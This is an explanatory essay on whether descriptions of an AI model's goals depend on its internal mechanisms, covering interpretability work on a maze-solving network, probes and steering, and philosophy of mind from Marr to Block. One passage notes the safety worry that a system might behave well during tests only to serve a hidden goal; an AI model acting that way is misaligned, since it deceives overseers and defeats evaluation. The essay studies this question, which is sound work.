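# Do descriptions of an AI model's goals depend on its mechanisms?

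## What it means for a goal description to depend on a mechanism

People explain the behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two ways. Sometimes they name a goal, saying that a chess program gave up its queen because it wants to win, or that a chatbot praised a bad poem because it aims to please. Sometimes they trace the computation that produced the move or the praise. A goal description is a statement that a system wants, aims at or prefers something, which someone uses to explain or predict what the system does. A mechanism is the parts of a system, their activity and their organisation, which together produce a behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for mechanisms inside AI systems, partly in the hope of learning the systems' goals. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) counts learning a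 system's goals among the field's main uses for AI safety. This hope makes sense only if a system's goals are connected to its mechanism, and the connection could take more than one form.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a program that receives a picture of a maze containing a piece of cheese and moves through the maze one square at a time. Suppose it turns left at a fork. One explanation is that it wants the cheese and the cheese is to the left. The other describes the calculation that produced the move. About halfway through that calculation, the program produces 32,768 numbers arranged in 128 grids, and in eleven of those grids the pattern of numbers follows the position of the cheese. Later steps combine that pattern with others to raise the probability of moving left. When Mini and colleagues set one of the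 32,768 numbers to a large positive value, at a position they chose, the program often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

Both explanations predict the left turn, so the turn gives no reason to prefer one. People disagree about how the two explanations are related. On one view, the program wants cheese because of what those numbers do, and a close study of the numbers could show that "wants cheese" was imprecise or wrong. On the other view, neither explanation is more basic than the other, and each is the right one for some purposes.

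### Reading a network

The maze program is a neural network, which is built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. A training procedure sets the network's 3.5 million adjustable numbers, including these weights. It runs the network on many mazes and shifts the numbers, a little at a time, towards whatever earned more reward, which in this case came from reaching the cheese. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, the numbers that the units pass on while the network processes a particular maze, change with each input. The last layer gives a probability for each move. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, works in the same general way, but its last layer gives a probability for each possible next piece of text.

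Since no programmer chose the weights, researchers have to find out what each part of a network does. They often look for features, which are patterns in the activations that respond to a recognisable concept. The grids that follow the cheese are one example. Chalmers discusses another from a 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, where one pattern became active in response to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. Only the pattern can be part of a mechanism. But Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers also sometimes use "feature" for the thing outside the network, such as the bridge.

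A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs with known answers, record the activations, and train the classifier to predict the answers from those activations alone. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2023 with a network that plays the board game Othello, in an experiment that Chalmers reviews. Their probes could detect from the activations whether, say, a black tile lay on square e4. A probe's accuracy can show that the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it, just as a tree doesn't use the information about past rainfall in its rings.

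Researchers test whether a model uses a pattern by steering, which means adding the pattern to the activations or removing it and seeing how the behaviour changes. When Li and colleagues changed the activations from "black tile on e4" to "white tile on e4", the network made moves consistent with a white tile there. When researchers amplified the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model talked about the bridge constantly. Changing the single number in the maze network was also steering.

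### Marr's three levels

The usual vocabulary for sorting such explanations comes from the vision scientist David Marr, author of *Vision* (1982). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes his three levels as computational (what a system computes and why), algorithmic (the procedure and the representations it operates on) and implementational (the physical hardware). Marr illustrated the scheme with bird flight, an example that *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) retells. Aerodynamics explains why birds can fly at all, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it.

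For the maze network, the top level is a rule that maps a picture of a maze to a move towards the cheese. The middle level is the procedure for computing that move. Some grids track the cheese's position and, according to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, many grids in the last stage before the output amount to an instruction to go up, right, down or left. The bottom level is a computer chip. Interpretability researchers work almost entirely at the middle level, and the mechanisms they describe belong there because the same network could run on a different chip with the same activations.

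A goal description doesn't fit neatly into Marr's top level. At that level, Marr first asks for "the goal of the computation", in a passage reproduced in Boza's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. A pocket calculator's computation has a goal in that sense, but nobody supposes that the calculator wants the right sum. Attributing a goal to the system itself adds a further claim, roughly that it would reach the same result by other routes if circumstances changed.

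The order of Marr's levels also does not settle which level explains which. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, argue that understanding a mechanism requires all three, partly because the computational level relates the mechanism to the environment that determines what it needs to compute. Someone who accepts this can still hold that goals depend on mechanisms, but cannot treat the computational level as a mere abbreviation of the other two.

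### Three meanings of "depends"

In its weakest sense, the claim that goals depend on mechanisms means that a system's mechanism and surroundings together fix its goals. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) defines one set of properties as supervening on another if and only if no two things can differ in the first without differing in the second. The entry gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. Her copy must have the same shapes and colours in the same places, but it can have a different price, because a painting's price depends on facts outside the canvas, such as who painted it.

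Goals might be like colours in this respect or like prices, so a careful version of the claim includes the surroundings. Let M(x) stand for the whole mechanism of a system x, E(x) for its surroundings and history, and G(x) for its goals. Then for any possible systems x and y:

if M(x) = M(y) and E(x) = E(y), then G(x) = G(y).

G is a function of M and E. Many different mechanisms may map to the same goal, which philosophers call multiple realisation, and in that case nobody can infer the mechanism from the goal.

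Supervenience is a weak claim. According to the Stanford entry, nearly everyone accepts some version of it for minds and bodies, including followers of Descartes who think the mind is separate from the body. They only need to add that laws of nature connect the two.

Explanatory dependence is a stronger claim than supervenience. It holds when one description is true because of what another describes, and not the other way round. The explaining facts are then the base, and they are more fundamental than what they explain. The entry on supervenience in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives two reasons why supervenience does not guarantee explanatory dependence. First, the area of a circle supervenes on its radius and the radius supervenes on the area, but each cannot hold because of the other. Second, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on the colour of somebody's T-shirt, simply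 because arithmetic cannot vary at all and so cannot vary without a change in the shirt's colour, but that colour does not explain why 2 + 2 = 4.

Requiring a connection in nature does little to exclude such oddities. The Stanford entry gives the example of the Wiedemann-Franz law, by which a metal's electrical conductivity varies with its thermal conductivity. Each supervenes on the other as a matter of physical law, but physicists explain both by the movement of electrons. The philosopher Simon Blackburn remarked of supervenience that "what is interesting is the reason why it holds". A network's goals and its activations could also vary together for several different reasons.

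Evidential dependence is the claim that one must look inside a system to find out whether a description of its goals is true. This claim does not follow from supervenience or explanatory dependence. The relations among a table's atoms fix and explain its solidity, but anyone can find out that the table is solid by leaning on it.

Some facts about a model's goals can also be learned without looking inside it. During the maze network's training, the cheese was always in a small region at the top right, so "it wants the cheese" and "it wants the top right corner" predicted much the same behaviour. Researchers could test the two descriptions just by putting the cheese elsewhere and watching what the network did. In some of the new mazes, it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

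Philosophers have long disagreed about how much an interpreter needs to know to identify a person's beliefs and desires. According to Chalmers, Donald Davidson allowed an imagined interpreter only the person's behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, is like Davidson's approach in this respect. Chalmers proposes a version of Lewis's project for AI, in which the interpreter uses a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with the relevant facts about its environment, to work out what the network believes and wants.

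Behaviour is a poor guide to a system's goal when the system has a mistaken picture of the world. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on a grid presented as text. A wrong move might mean that the model was not pursuing the goal, or that its map of the grid was wrong. The researchers trained probes to recover this map from the model's activations, and found that on average 57.9% of the wrong moves were correct for the recovered map. An observer with only the moves and the true grid would have counted all of those moves against the goal description.

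This supports looking inside the model, but less strongly than one might think from the percentage, because the model had only four moves to choose from and some of the matches will be luck. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations one layer at a time, at the positions in the text where their probes had found the map, the model's choice of moves did not change. They saw an effect only when they altered all the layers together at other positions. The probes found information about the grid, but this does not show that the model was using it to navigate.

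### The argument for explanatory dependence

Of these claims, only explanatory dependence would make a mechanism the base for a goal description. One argument for it goes as follows.

1. Given an input, a network's mechanism produces everything that the network does. The arithmetic leads from input to output and leaves no gap for a want to fill.
2. If a goal description of a network is true, what makes it true is something about what the network does or would do, what goes on inside it, or how it stands to its surroundings.
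3. So two networks with the same mechanism and the same surroundings cannot differ in their goals.
4. This is not a brute fact. Something explains it.
5. The best explanation is that having a goal consists in having a mechanism, in suitable surroundings, that takes in information about some outcome and turns it into behaviour that tends to bring the outcome about.
6. One can describe the mechanism in full without mentioning the goal, whereas nobody can say what makes the goal description true without mentioning something that the mechanism does.
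7. Therefore the goal description holds because of the mechanism and the surroundings, and not the other way round.

The first three steps are fairly uncontroversial for a neural network, since anyone with the weights can rerun the calculation. The fourth has more general support. According to the Stanford entry, few supervenience claims plausibly lack an explanation, and a person who insists on one that does can seem to be appealing to a mystery.

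The fifth step must establish more. Chalmers finds two main ideas in philosophers' theories of what makes an internal state represent something. A state represents cheese if it carries information about cheese, or if it drives behaviour directed at cheese. The eleven grids in the maze network fit both ideas well. But they would also fit both if they encoded only where the cheese is, which is closer to a belief than to a desire. Some other part of the mechanism must make the network approach that location, and we can't identify that part from the grids alone. Chalmers makes a related complaint about probes, which suit belief-like states but have no obvious extension to goals.

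*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives a stricter test. Roughly, an agent is goal-directed in the mechanistic sense if we can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal, with the goal confined to a fairly compact part. A network that passed would be an excellent case for the fifth step. If a network failed because its pursuit of cheese was spread over many overlapping parts, it is less clear that it would therefore lack the goal.

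The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and the Explanatory Primacy of the Physical* suggests on behalf of Davidson, who never argued the point, that the physical comes before the mental in explanation because every mental event is physical while many physical events are not mental. Similarly, any wanting that a network does is computation, but most of its computation is not wanting. This shows that computation is the wider category, but not that it explains the wanting. For that, the argument relies on the sixth step, that a full account of the mechanism need not mention the goal.

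Even if every step holds, the conclusion is about explanation and leaves open whether the dependence is also evidential. Showing evidential dependence requires the further premise that two systems could behave alike in every test anyone can run and still differ internally in a way that matters to their goals. Safety researchers worry about such a pair, in which one system behaves well because it has the goals its developers intended and the other behaves well during tests because doing so serves some other goal.

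### What looking inside could show

If goal descriptions depend on mechanisms, research on a particular network could confirm, revise or refute a description of its goal. Researchers could confirm and explain the description "wants the cheese" if they found parts of the maze network that track the cheese and traced how those parts make the network approach it. They could also revise the description, say to "wants the cheese when the cheese is close, and otherwise the corner". An example of refutation would be a maze runner that only keeps the wall on its right. In a maze whose walls are all connected, it will eventually reach the cheese, and an observer might well conclude that it wants cheese. Studying its mechanism would refute that description by showing that nothing inside it responds to cheese and that it would take the same route if there were none.

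The vocabulary used to describe goals may also change. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland regard belief and desire as crude notions of folk psychology and have pressed for better ones. Chalmers accepts that research on AI may replace even "goal" with more exact categories, but he expects something close to goals and models of the world to survive, because it is so hard to explain either people or AI systems without them.

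A goal description can be less fundamental than a description of the mechanism and still be true. Solidity is less fundamental than the arrangement of atoms, but tables are still solid. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that the availability of a low-level description in terms of algorithms does not make a description in terms of agency incorrect. Neuroscientists can describe a voter as a network of firing cells, but she still voted for the party she preferred. If an underlying mechanism were enough to refute a goal, people would have no goals either, since brains consist of cells that have no goals. List's argument removes an objection to goal descriptions in general but doesn't support any particular one. The runner that follows the wall and the runner that seeks the cheese both have algorithms, and finding out which one has the goal requires examining those algorithms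 or running a well-chosen test of behaviour.

The dependence itself might fail, in any of four ways.

- Detail about the mechanism may be irrelevant, in the sense that once the goal is given, further facts about how the system realises it make no difference to the behaviour in question.
- Things outside the system may partly fix the goal, as with the mouse imagined by Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, which learns to search for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow.
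- There may be no single base, because several levels of description, or several ways of dividing a network into parts, are equally legitimate and none underlies all the others.
- It may be possible to describe the mechanism only by using the goal, since researchers typically begin, as Williams and colleagues note, from a behaviour that calls for explanation, and may have no way to pick out the relevant parts except by what they contribute to it.

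## When lower-level detail adds nothing: Putnam's peg and board

A wooden board has two holes, a circle 1 inch across and a square 1 inch on each side. A rigid cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch along each edge, goes through the square hole but not the round one. The geometric explanation is that the peg is slightly narrower than the square hole, but each of its faces measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, too wide for the round one. Someone with enough computing power could instead calculate the same result from the position and speed of every particle in the peg and the board. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used this example in the 1970s, thought the calculation would be a very poor explanation, if it was one at all.

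*Putnam on reductionism* (Lugg) quotes a 1973 version of the argument, in which Putnam held that deducing an event is not the same as explaining it, because an explanation has to bring out the relevant features of a situation and not bury them in irrelevant information. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) discusses a 1975 version. In that version, Putnam did not mind whether people called the particle story a "terrible" explanation or no explanation at all, but he insisted that the geometrical explanation was objectively better because it is more general. It applies to any rigid peg and board with those dimensions, whatever their material, and it would still hold if the particles were slightly different.

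Putnam's real interest was in minds. In the 1975 paper *Philosophy and our mental life*, he addressed people's fear that their behaviour might turn out to be "really explained by something mechanical", and argued that this can't happen. For a maze-running network, the goal description "wants the cheese" would correspond to the geometry and the activations to the particles. If the comparison holds, a researcher who already knows that the network wants the cheese gains nothing by tracing the activations that led to a left turn.

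Putnam's argument allows for some kinds of dependence, and he never denied that the peg is square and rigid because of how its particles are arranged. According to Sober, both sides of the dispute agree that a system's lower-level properties determine its higher-level properties at any given moment. They disagree about whether the lower-level properties also explain what the system does next.

Sober thinks the particle story does explain why the peg went through the hole. "There is a difference between explaining too much and not explaining at all," he writes, and he contrasts that story with the claim that the peg went through because it was green. The particles, unlike the colour, played a part in what happened. Scientists who find out which ingredients of cigarette smoke cause cancer have added to the explanation of why smokers get it, even if the ingredients differ between brands. Sober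 considers the choice between a broad and a detailed explanation a matter of taste.

### Many mechanisms, one law

In *Special Sciences*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1974) used the variety of possible mechanisms to argue that sciences such as economics and psychology are independent of physics. His example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value, people spend the one with less silver and keep the other. Every payment is a physical event, but some involve strings of shell beads, some dollar bills and some a signed cheque, so a physical description of them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of dissimilar things joined by "or".

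Reducing Gresham's law to physics in Fodor's strict sense would require a bridge law stating that something is a monetary exchange if and only if it has physical property P, where P is a kind that appears in the laws of physics. Fodor thought it very unlikely that any such P exists. He thought the long list couldn't serve as P, because joining two laws with "or" does not make a third. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but it isn't a law that sunlight on plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat. Sober is less troubled by lists. The law that water boils above 100°C could also be written as a list of temperatures, and he finds that a higher-level law becomes less mysterious when it is derived from a list of lower-level ones.

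Fodor expected psychology to be like economics, since a machine might obey the laws of psychology without having neurons. Two maze networks with different weights that both pursue cheese would be a small-scale example. We could generalise that both turn towards cheese when they detect it, even without a single description of the activations that fits both.

Fodor still thought that mechanisms matter. For him, the main point of reduction was to explain how physical mechanisms make events conform to the laws of the other sciences. Mechanisms also explain why those laws have exceptions. "Even where the spirit is willing, the flesh is often weak," as he put it, and a psychologist may have to leave it to a physiologist to explain the lapse. So even on Fodor's view, if a network has the goal of reaching the cheese but turns the wrong way, there is reason to look inside it.

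### Kim's two replies

Jaegwon Kim, the best-known critic of this position, argued that it leaves mental states with no causal role. Suppose that a network's activations are sufficient to cause a left turn, and that wanting the cheese is distinct from having those activations. The turn then appears to have two sufficient causes. This can happen, as when two gunmen shoot the same victim through the heart at the same moment, but it would be absurd to suppose that every action is such a coincidence. So we have to give up one of the causes. We can't give up the physical one if every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause, a principle philosophers call causal closure. Kim therefore asks, in a passage quoted in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, "how is a mental cause also possible?"

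Giving up supervenience would not help. According to Metapsychology's review of Kim's *Mind in a Physical World*, Kim argued that if mental events did not supervene on physical ones, they would have to act on the physical world from outside, which would break causal closure. If they do supervene, then every mental event occurs with a physical event that is already sufficient for the effect.

This exclusion argument is hard to use in support of interpretability research, because it gives no reason to stop at the level where interpretability researchers work. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, considers whether the argument would strip causal power from every level above fundamental physics. A computer chip stores each activation as a pattern of electric charge. If the activations leave no causal role for the goal, then the charge seems to leave none for the activations, and the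 particles none for the charge. The argument may still show that something is wrong with positing distinct causes at different levels.

Kim's other reply accepts that mechanisms vary and denies that this prevents reduction. In Kim (1992), *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, he concedes that no single physical state goes with pain in every creature that can feel it. One neural state might realise pain in humans, another in reptiles, and something else again in Martians. But he thinks that within each type of physical structure there can still be a strict law. Restricted to systems of structure type T, it would say:

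a system has mental state M if and only if it has physical state P.

This is reduction kind by kind, or local reduction. Kim supports it by imagining an engineer who wants to build a system with a certain psychology. To control when a mental state occurs, the engineer has to build in a physical state that is both necessary and sufficient for it in that system. If the system has back-up mechanisms, the physical state can be a list of alternatives. Researchers who steer a network are in much the same position. Local reduction would also remove the problem of exclusion, because if wanting the cheese in this network just is having a certain mechanism, there is only one cause, not two competing ones.

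Local reductions sacrifice generality. McClamrock reports in *Emergence Unscathed* that Kim concluded mental kinds with many different mechanisms would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, draws a similar consequence, that the psychologies of humans, apes, Martians and robots would have to be different sciences. Fodor had already objected to dividing kinds by mechanism. If economists recognised as many kinds of money as there are physical forms of it, they would have no general laws. How much this matters for neural networks depends on how alike their mechanisms are. If networks that learn the same task usually arrive at the same mechanism, one local reduction could cover thousands of them, but if each training run produces a different mechanism, "wants the cheese" would need a new reduction for each network.

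### Causes that are just enough

The philosopher Stephen Yablo answered the exclusion argument with the idea that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means roughly that it should include enough detail to produce the effect and no more. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, explains the idea with an example of Yablo's. A pigeon has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. It seems better to say that the target's being red caused the peck than that its being scarlet did. Yablo's definition makes a property C proportional to an effect E when two conditions hold:

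- if some less specific property had been present without C, E would not have happened;
- if C had been present in some other specific form, E would still have happened.

Red meets both conditions, because the pigeon would not have pecked at a target that wasn't red, and would have pecked at a maroon one. Scarlet fails the first condition, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a target that was another shade of red. On this view, a goal is related to its mechanism roughly as red is to scarlet, so the goal can cause behaviour even though a mechanism underlies it, just as the target's redness can cause the peck even though the target is scarlet.

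Christian List and Peter Menzies go further. They call a higher-level causal relation realisation-insensitive if it would still hold if the mechanism that realises it changed. In that case, they locate the cause at the higher level and say that the truth of the higher-level claim excludes the lower-level one. If the relation is sensitive to such changes, they locate the cause at the lower level. So either the goal or the mechanism can be excluded as the cause, depending on facts about the system.

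McDonnell (2016) argues that proportionality can't protect higher-level causes from exclusion. Requiring causes to be proportional certainly creates a difficulty. Woodward describes an example by Lawrence Shapiro and Sober in which one quantity, X, determines another, Y, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. "X = 3" is therefore more specific than necessary, but it would be absurd to deny that X's being 3 made Y equal 6.

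Woodward therefore treats proportionality as a matter of degree and separates it from truth. The claim that the scarlet colour made the pigeon peck is true, but it leaves out what would have happened with maroon. A full list of which shades the pigeon pecks at would leave nothing out, and Woodward counts it as just as good as the explanation in terms of red. In the peg case, this means that the geometrical explanation is no worse than the particle explanation, so we are entitled to use it. It need not be better, which is less than Putnam wanted to show.

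### Woodward's test

For Woodward, what entitles us to leave out the detail is a relation he calls conditional irrelevance. He defines it in words, and for systems without any element of chance, but notes that the same ideas extend to probabilities. In symbols, for a goal and a mechanism, detail about the mechanism is irrelevant given goal g if

P(A | do(M = m)) has the same value for every mechanism m that realises g.

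A is the action we want to explain, such as turning left at a fork, and P is its probability. M is a variable that ranges over possible mechanisms, and m is one of them. The expression do(M = m) means that someone puts mechanism m in place, rather than finding a system that already has it. This matters because networks that share a mechanism may also share other things, such as the mazes they trained on, and those might be what affects the turn.

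Woodward adds two requirements. The goal must make a difference to the action, and the mechanism must also make a difference when the goal isn't held fixed. The second requirement distinguishes the colour of Sober's green peg from its particles. Repainting the peg would never change whether it fits, so its colour is irrelevant. Rearranging its particles could change whether it fits, for instance by turning the cube into a ball. The particles stop mattering only once we fix the peg's shape, size and rigidity.

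Conditional irrelevance is a much stronger claim than multiple realisation, because it requires all the mechanisms that realise the goal to lead to the action with the same probability. The argument from Putnam and Fodor therefore has a gap, since the fact that many mechanisms could realise a goal does not show that we can ignore which one is present.

A description close to the action itself would also pass the test too easily. "Is about to turn left" makes every further detail irrelevant to whether the network turns left, but it explains almost nothing. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, raises this sort of objection to Woodward's approach, arguing that his standards favour explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are nearly empty. In one of her examples, the supposed cause of the pigeon's peck is that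 either it saw a red target, or someone tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its brain. Woodward replies that these should remain separate variables because an experimenter can change each independently, and a blindfold would stop the red target from working but not the tickling. A goal description avoids emptiness differently, by applying to more than one action. From "wants the cheese", we can also predict that the network would have turned right if the cheese had been on the right.

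The formula mentions interventions on the mechanism rather than the goal because we can't give a network a goal without giving it some mechanism that realises the goal. If every such mechanism has the same effect, we can talk about the effect of the goal itself. If their effects differ, "make the network want the cheese" is an ambiguous instruction, and the result of following it depends on which mechanism we install. Woodward finds the same ambiguity in the pigeon case, where "make the target some colour other than scarlet" leads to a peck if we choose maroon but not if we choose blue.

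### A toy example

Suppose that there are just four possible mechanisms for a maze runner. Two of them realise "wants the cheese" and two realise "wants the corner". The runner comes to a fork with the cheese on the left and the corner on the right. These probabilities are invented for illustration:

| Mechanism | Goal | Probability of turning left in familiar mazes | Probability of turning left in unfamiliar mazes |
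|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | cheese | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| m2 | cheese | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| m3 | corner | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| m4 | corner | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In familiar mazes, the example meets all of Woodward's conditions. The goal makes a difference, because changing it from the cheese to the corner lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.2. The mechanism also makes a difference, because replacing m1 with m3 lowers the probability by the same amount. But replacing m1 with m2, or m3 with m4, leaves it unchanged. Someone who knows the goal can therefore ignore the mechanism when predicting the turn.

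In unfamiliar mazes, which might be larger than any in training, m2 turns left only 30% of the time. Now "wants the cheese" gives no definite probability. What an observer would see across many cheese-seeking runners depends on how common each mechanism is. Using a formula that Sober gives for such cases, the proportion that turn left is

0.9 × (share with m1) + 0.3 × (share with m2).

If the two mechanisms are equally common, the result is 0.6, which is not the probability for any runner. If nine runners in ten have m1, the result is 0.84, and the observer might easily conclude that wanting the cheese is still a reliable guide, even though it is a bad guide for a runner with m2.

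Lower-level detail is therefore irrelevant over a range of conditions, and it is safe to ignore only within that range. Woodward accepts this. He thinks it is reasonable for scientists to leave out detail that is irrelevant for nearly all mechanisms, or under the conditions most likely to occur. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, also describes cases in which fixing the higher-level facts makes some lower-level details irrelevant but not others. In the example, how m2 deals with large mazes matters to the turn, but most of its individual weights may not.

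One could defend the claim that mechanisms are irrelevant given the goal by redescribing the goal. Perhaps m2 never realised "wants the cheese" but only "wants the cheese in small mazes". This may be the right description of some runners. But if we redescribed the goal every time two mechanisms differed, each mechanism would have its own goal, and the claim would be true by definition.

A better reason to hesitate before blaming the goal is that m2, like a language model with a wrong map of its grid, might fail in large mazes because it loses track of where the cheese is. If so, the mechanism might become irrelevant again once we hold fixed both the goal and the belief about the cheese's location. But this may not always work. Woodward expects facts about the brain to make a difference to much human behaviour even when the psychological facts are fixed, and he recommends explanations that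 combine the two.

### Explaining the action and explaining the goal

Physicists can often say in advance why small details won't matter. Woodward quotes Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff's remark that without a separation between large and small scales, modeling a bulldozer would require modeling its quarks. The physics of the small parts shows why engineers can neglect them. To be equally confident about a neural network, we would need a reason to expect every mechanism for a goal to behave alike, including in untested situations. Studying the mechanisms is one way to find such a reason, so a justified decision to ignore them may depend on someone having studied them first.

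Woodward stresses that an explanation must show how one thing depends on another, and nobody can show how stock prices depend on particles. Neural networks also differ from bulldozers in that anyone who has the weights can write out every step from the maze to the move. In that sense, the lower-level account is available. But a single run shows only what happened with one maze and one set of weights. Finding out what the move depends on requires steering, and if the goal description is good, a great many changes to the activations will not affect the move.

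Woodward defines irrelevance relative to what we want to explain, so even a detail that is perfectly irrelevant to the left turn may be crucial to something else, including whether the network has the goal in the first place. For example, the peg's dimensions explain why it doesn't pass through the round hole, but only because the peg is rigid. A peg of soft butter with the same dimensions could be pushed through. The peg is rigid because of its particles and the bonds between them, not its geometry. Putnam himself granted, in the passage that Lugg discusses, that one can deduce the rigidity from the structure of the peg.

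Similarly, "it wants the cheese" may be all we need to explain a left turn, but it doesn't explain why the network wants the cheese. We could be asking about its training, or about what in the network now makes it true that it wants the cheese and not the corner. We can't answer either question with conditional irrelevance, because the test holds the goal fixed. We also have to know which mechanisms realise the goal before we can compare them. In the toy example, the table assigns m1 and m2 to the cheese, and m3 and m4 to the corner, so the example assumes that a runner's mechanism determines its goal.

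Putnam's peg example is therefore compatible with the claim that goal descriptions are true because of mechanisms. But it counts against the claim that adding detail about the mechanism always improves an explanation of an action.

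## Must something inside a system correspond to its goal? Two early test cases

In the toy example of four maze runners, each mechanism came with a goal already assigned. One view is that such an assignment is correct only if some part of the system represents the goal and drives the behaviour. Philosophers were arguing about this view long before interpretability research began, and two of their test cases were a chess program from the 1970s and a very small neural network from 1990.

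### The chess program and its queen

Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, recalls hearing the designer of one chess program criticise a rival program because "it thinks it should get its queen out early". Chess teachers warn beginners against this because opponents can gain time by attacking the queen with less valuable pieces. The remark was useful because anyone who believed it could plan to chase the queen. Yet nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Such a habit can arise from rules about other things. For instance, a program that scores positions by counting the squares its pieces can reach will tend to bring out its queen, which can reach more squares than any other piece.

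Dennett saw nothing wrong with the remark. Whoever makes it is taking the intentional stance, which means treating the program as a rational agent. We could also predict the program's moves from its design or from the physics of the machine, but either would take far longer. In Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if taking the intentional stance lets us predict its behaviour reliably and over a wide range, and there is no further inner fact to check.

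Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007) sums this up as the idea that beliefs are only theories we use to understand a creature or computer, not properties of it. This makes beliefs sound more like useful fictions than Dennett held. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found it. Suppose we record, for each of 100 games, whether the program moved its queen early. The full record takes 100 bits, one for each game. If the queen came out early in 95 games, we can write "always, except in these five", which takes 27 bits to identify the five and a few more to state the rule. If it came out early in 50 games, identifying the exceptions would take 97 bits and the rule would save nothing.

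So the designer's remark could describe something real without describing any part of the program. Dennett also accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which observer was right.

On this view, a discovery inside the program can't refute the remark directly, but it can suggest new predictions whose results could. If we found that the program was counting reachable squares, we would expect it to leave the queen on its starting square when another move opened up more squares. If it did, "it likes to have mobile pieces" would be a better description than the designer's.

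### Fodor's demand for a representation

Jerry Fodor, who defended the independence of psychology from physics, thought that having a belief or desire takes more than a pattern in behaviour. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he proposed that to believe or want something is to stand in a computational relation to an internal representation of it. According to representationalism about desire, as this view of wanting is called, a maze runner that wants the cheese would contain a symbol, or something like one, that means "I reach the cheese", and would use it in the way characteristic of desires.

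The main alternative is dispositionalism, on which wanting something is a matter of what the system would do. Robert Stalnaker's version runs roughly as follows:

a system desires p if and only if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about p if its beliefs were true.

Stalnaker defines belief similarly, by the actions that would satisfy the system's desires if the belief were true. We have to apply the two definitions together, because almost any action fits almost any desire if we can assign any beliefs we like.

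Fodor discussed the chess program in *Psychosemantics* (1987), where his slogan was "no intentional causation without explicit representation". He held that a thought must be explicitly represented if it takes part in a mental process, but that the rules that govern the process need not be. The program's habit of getting its queen out early could be part of those rules. If so, the program never has the thought that it should do this, though it presumably represents where the queen is.

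Dennett and Fodor therefore disagree about whether a system's real beliefs and goals could differ from the ones that best fit everything it does. In *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, Dennett (1991) discusses a frog that snaps at flies. Fodor had pointed out that the evolutionary history of frogs fits either the description that their visual system represents flies or the description that it represents small dark things. Dennett agrees, and concludes that beyond a certain point there is nothing more to find out about which one the frog represents. He denies that all the evidence about how a frog functions and lives could favour one belief while the frog actually had another. Fodor thought there must be a fact about which belief it has, fixed by a causal link between the frog's internal state and some property in the world.

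A representationalist would stop saying that the runner "wants the cheese" if they learned that no representation of cheese helped cause its moves, no matter how well the description had predicted them. On this view, the designer's remark about the queen would be a figure of speech.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that behaviour alone cannot show that a system is intelligent. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have written and stored every sensible conversation of that length. Each time a person types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next reply in it. Its replies are always sensible, but it only retrieves them. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that whether behaviour is intelligent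 depends partly on how the system produces it.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. If a person could choose among 1,000 sensible messages at each of 20 turns, the table would need replies for 10^60 sequences, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. Any real machine that converses this well must produce its replies in a way that needs less storage, so good conversation is still strong evidence that a machine is not using a table.

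But small lookup tables are easy to build. There are 192 possible mazes made of nine rooms in a square with exactly one route between any two rooms. The runner can start in any of the nine rooms and the cheese can be in any of the other eight, so a programmer would need to store the correct move for only 13,824 situations. Within these mazes, no behavioural test could distinguish a runner that looked up its moves from one that worked out a route. A dispositionalist must either say that both want the cheese or add a condition about how they choose their moves.

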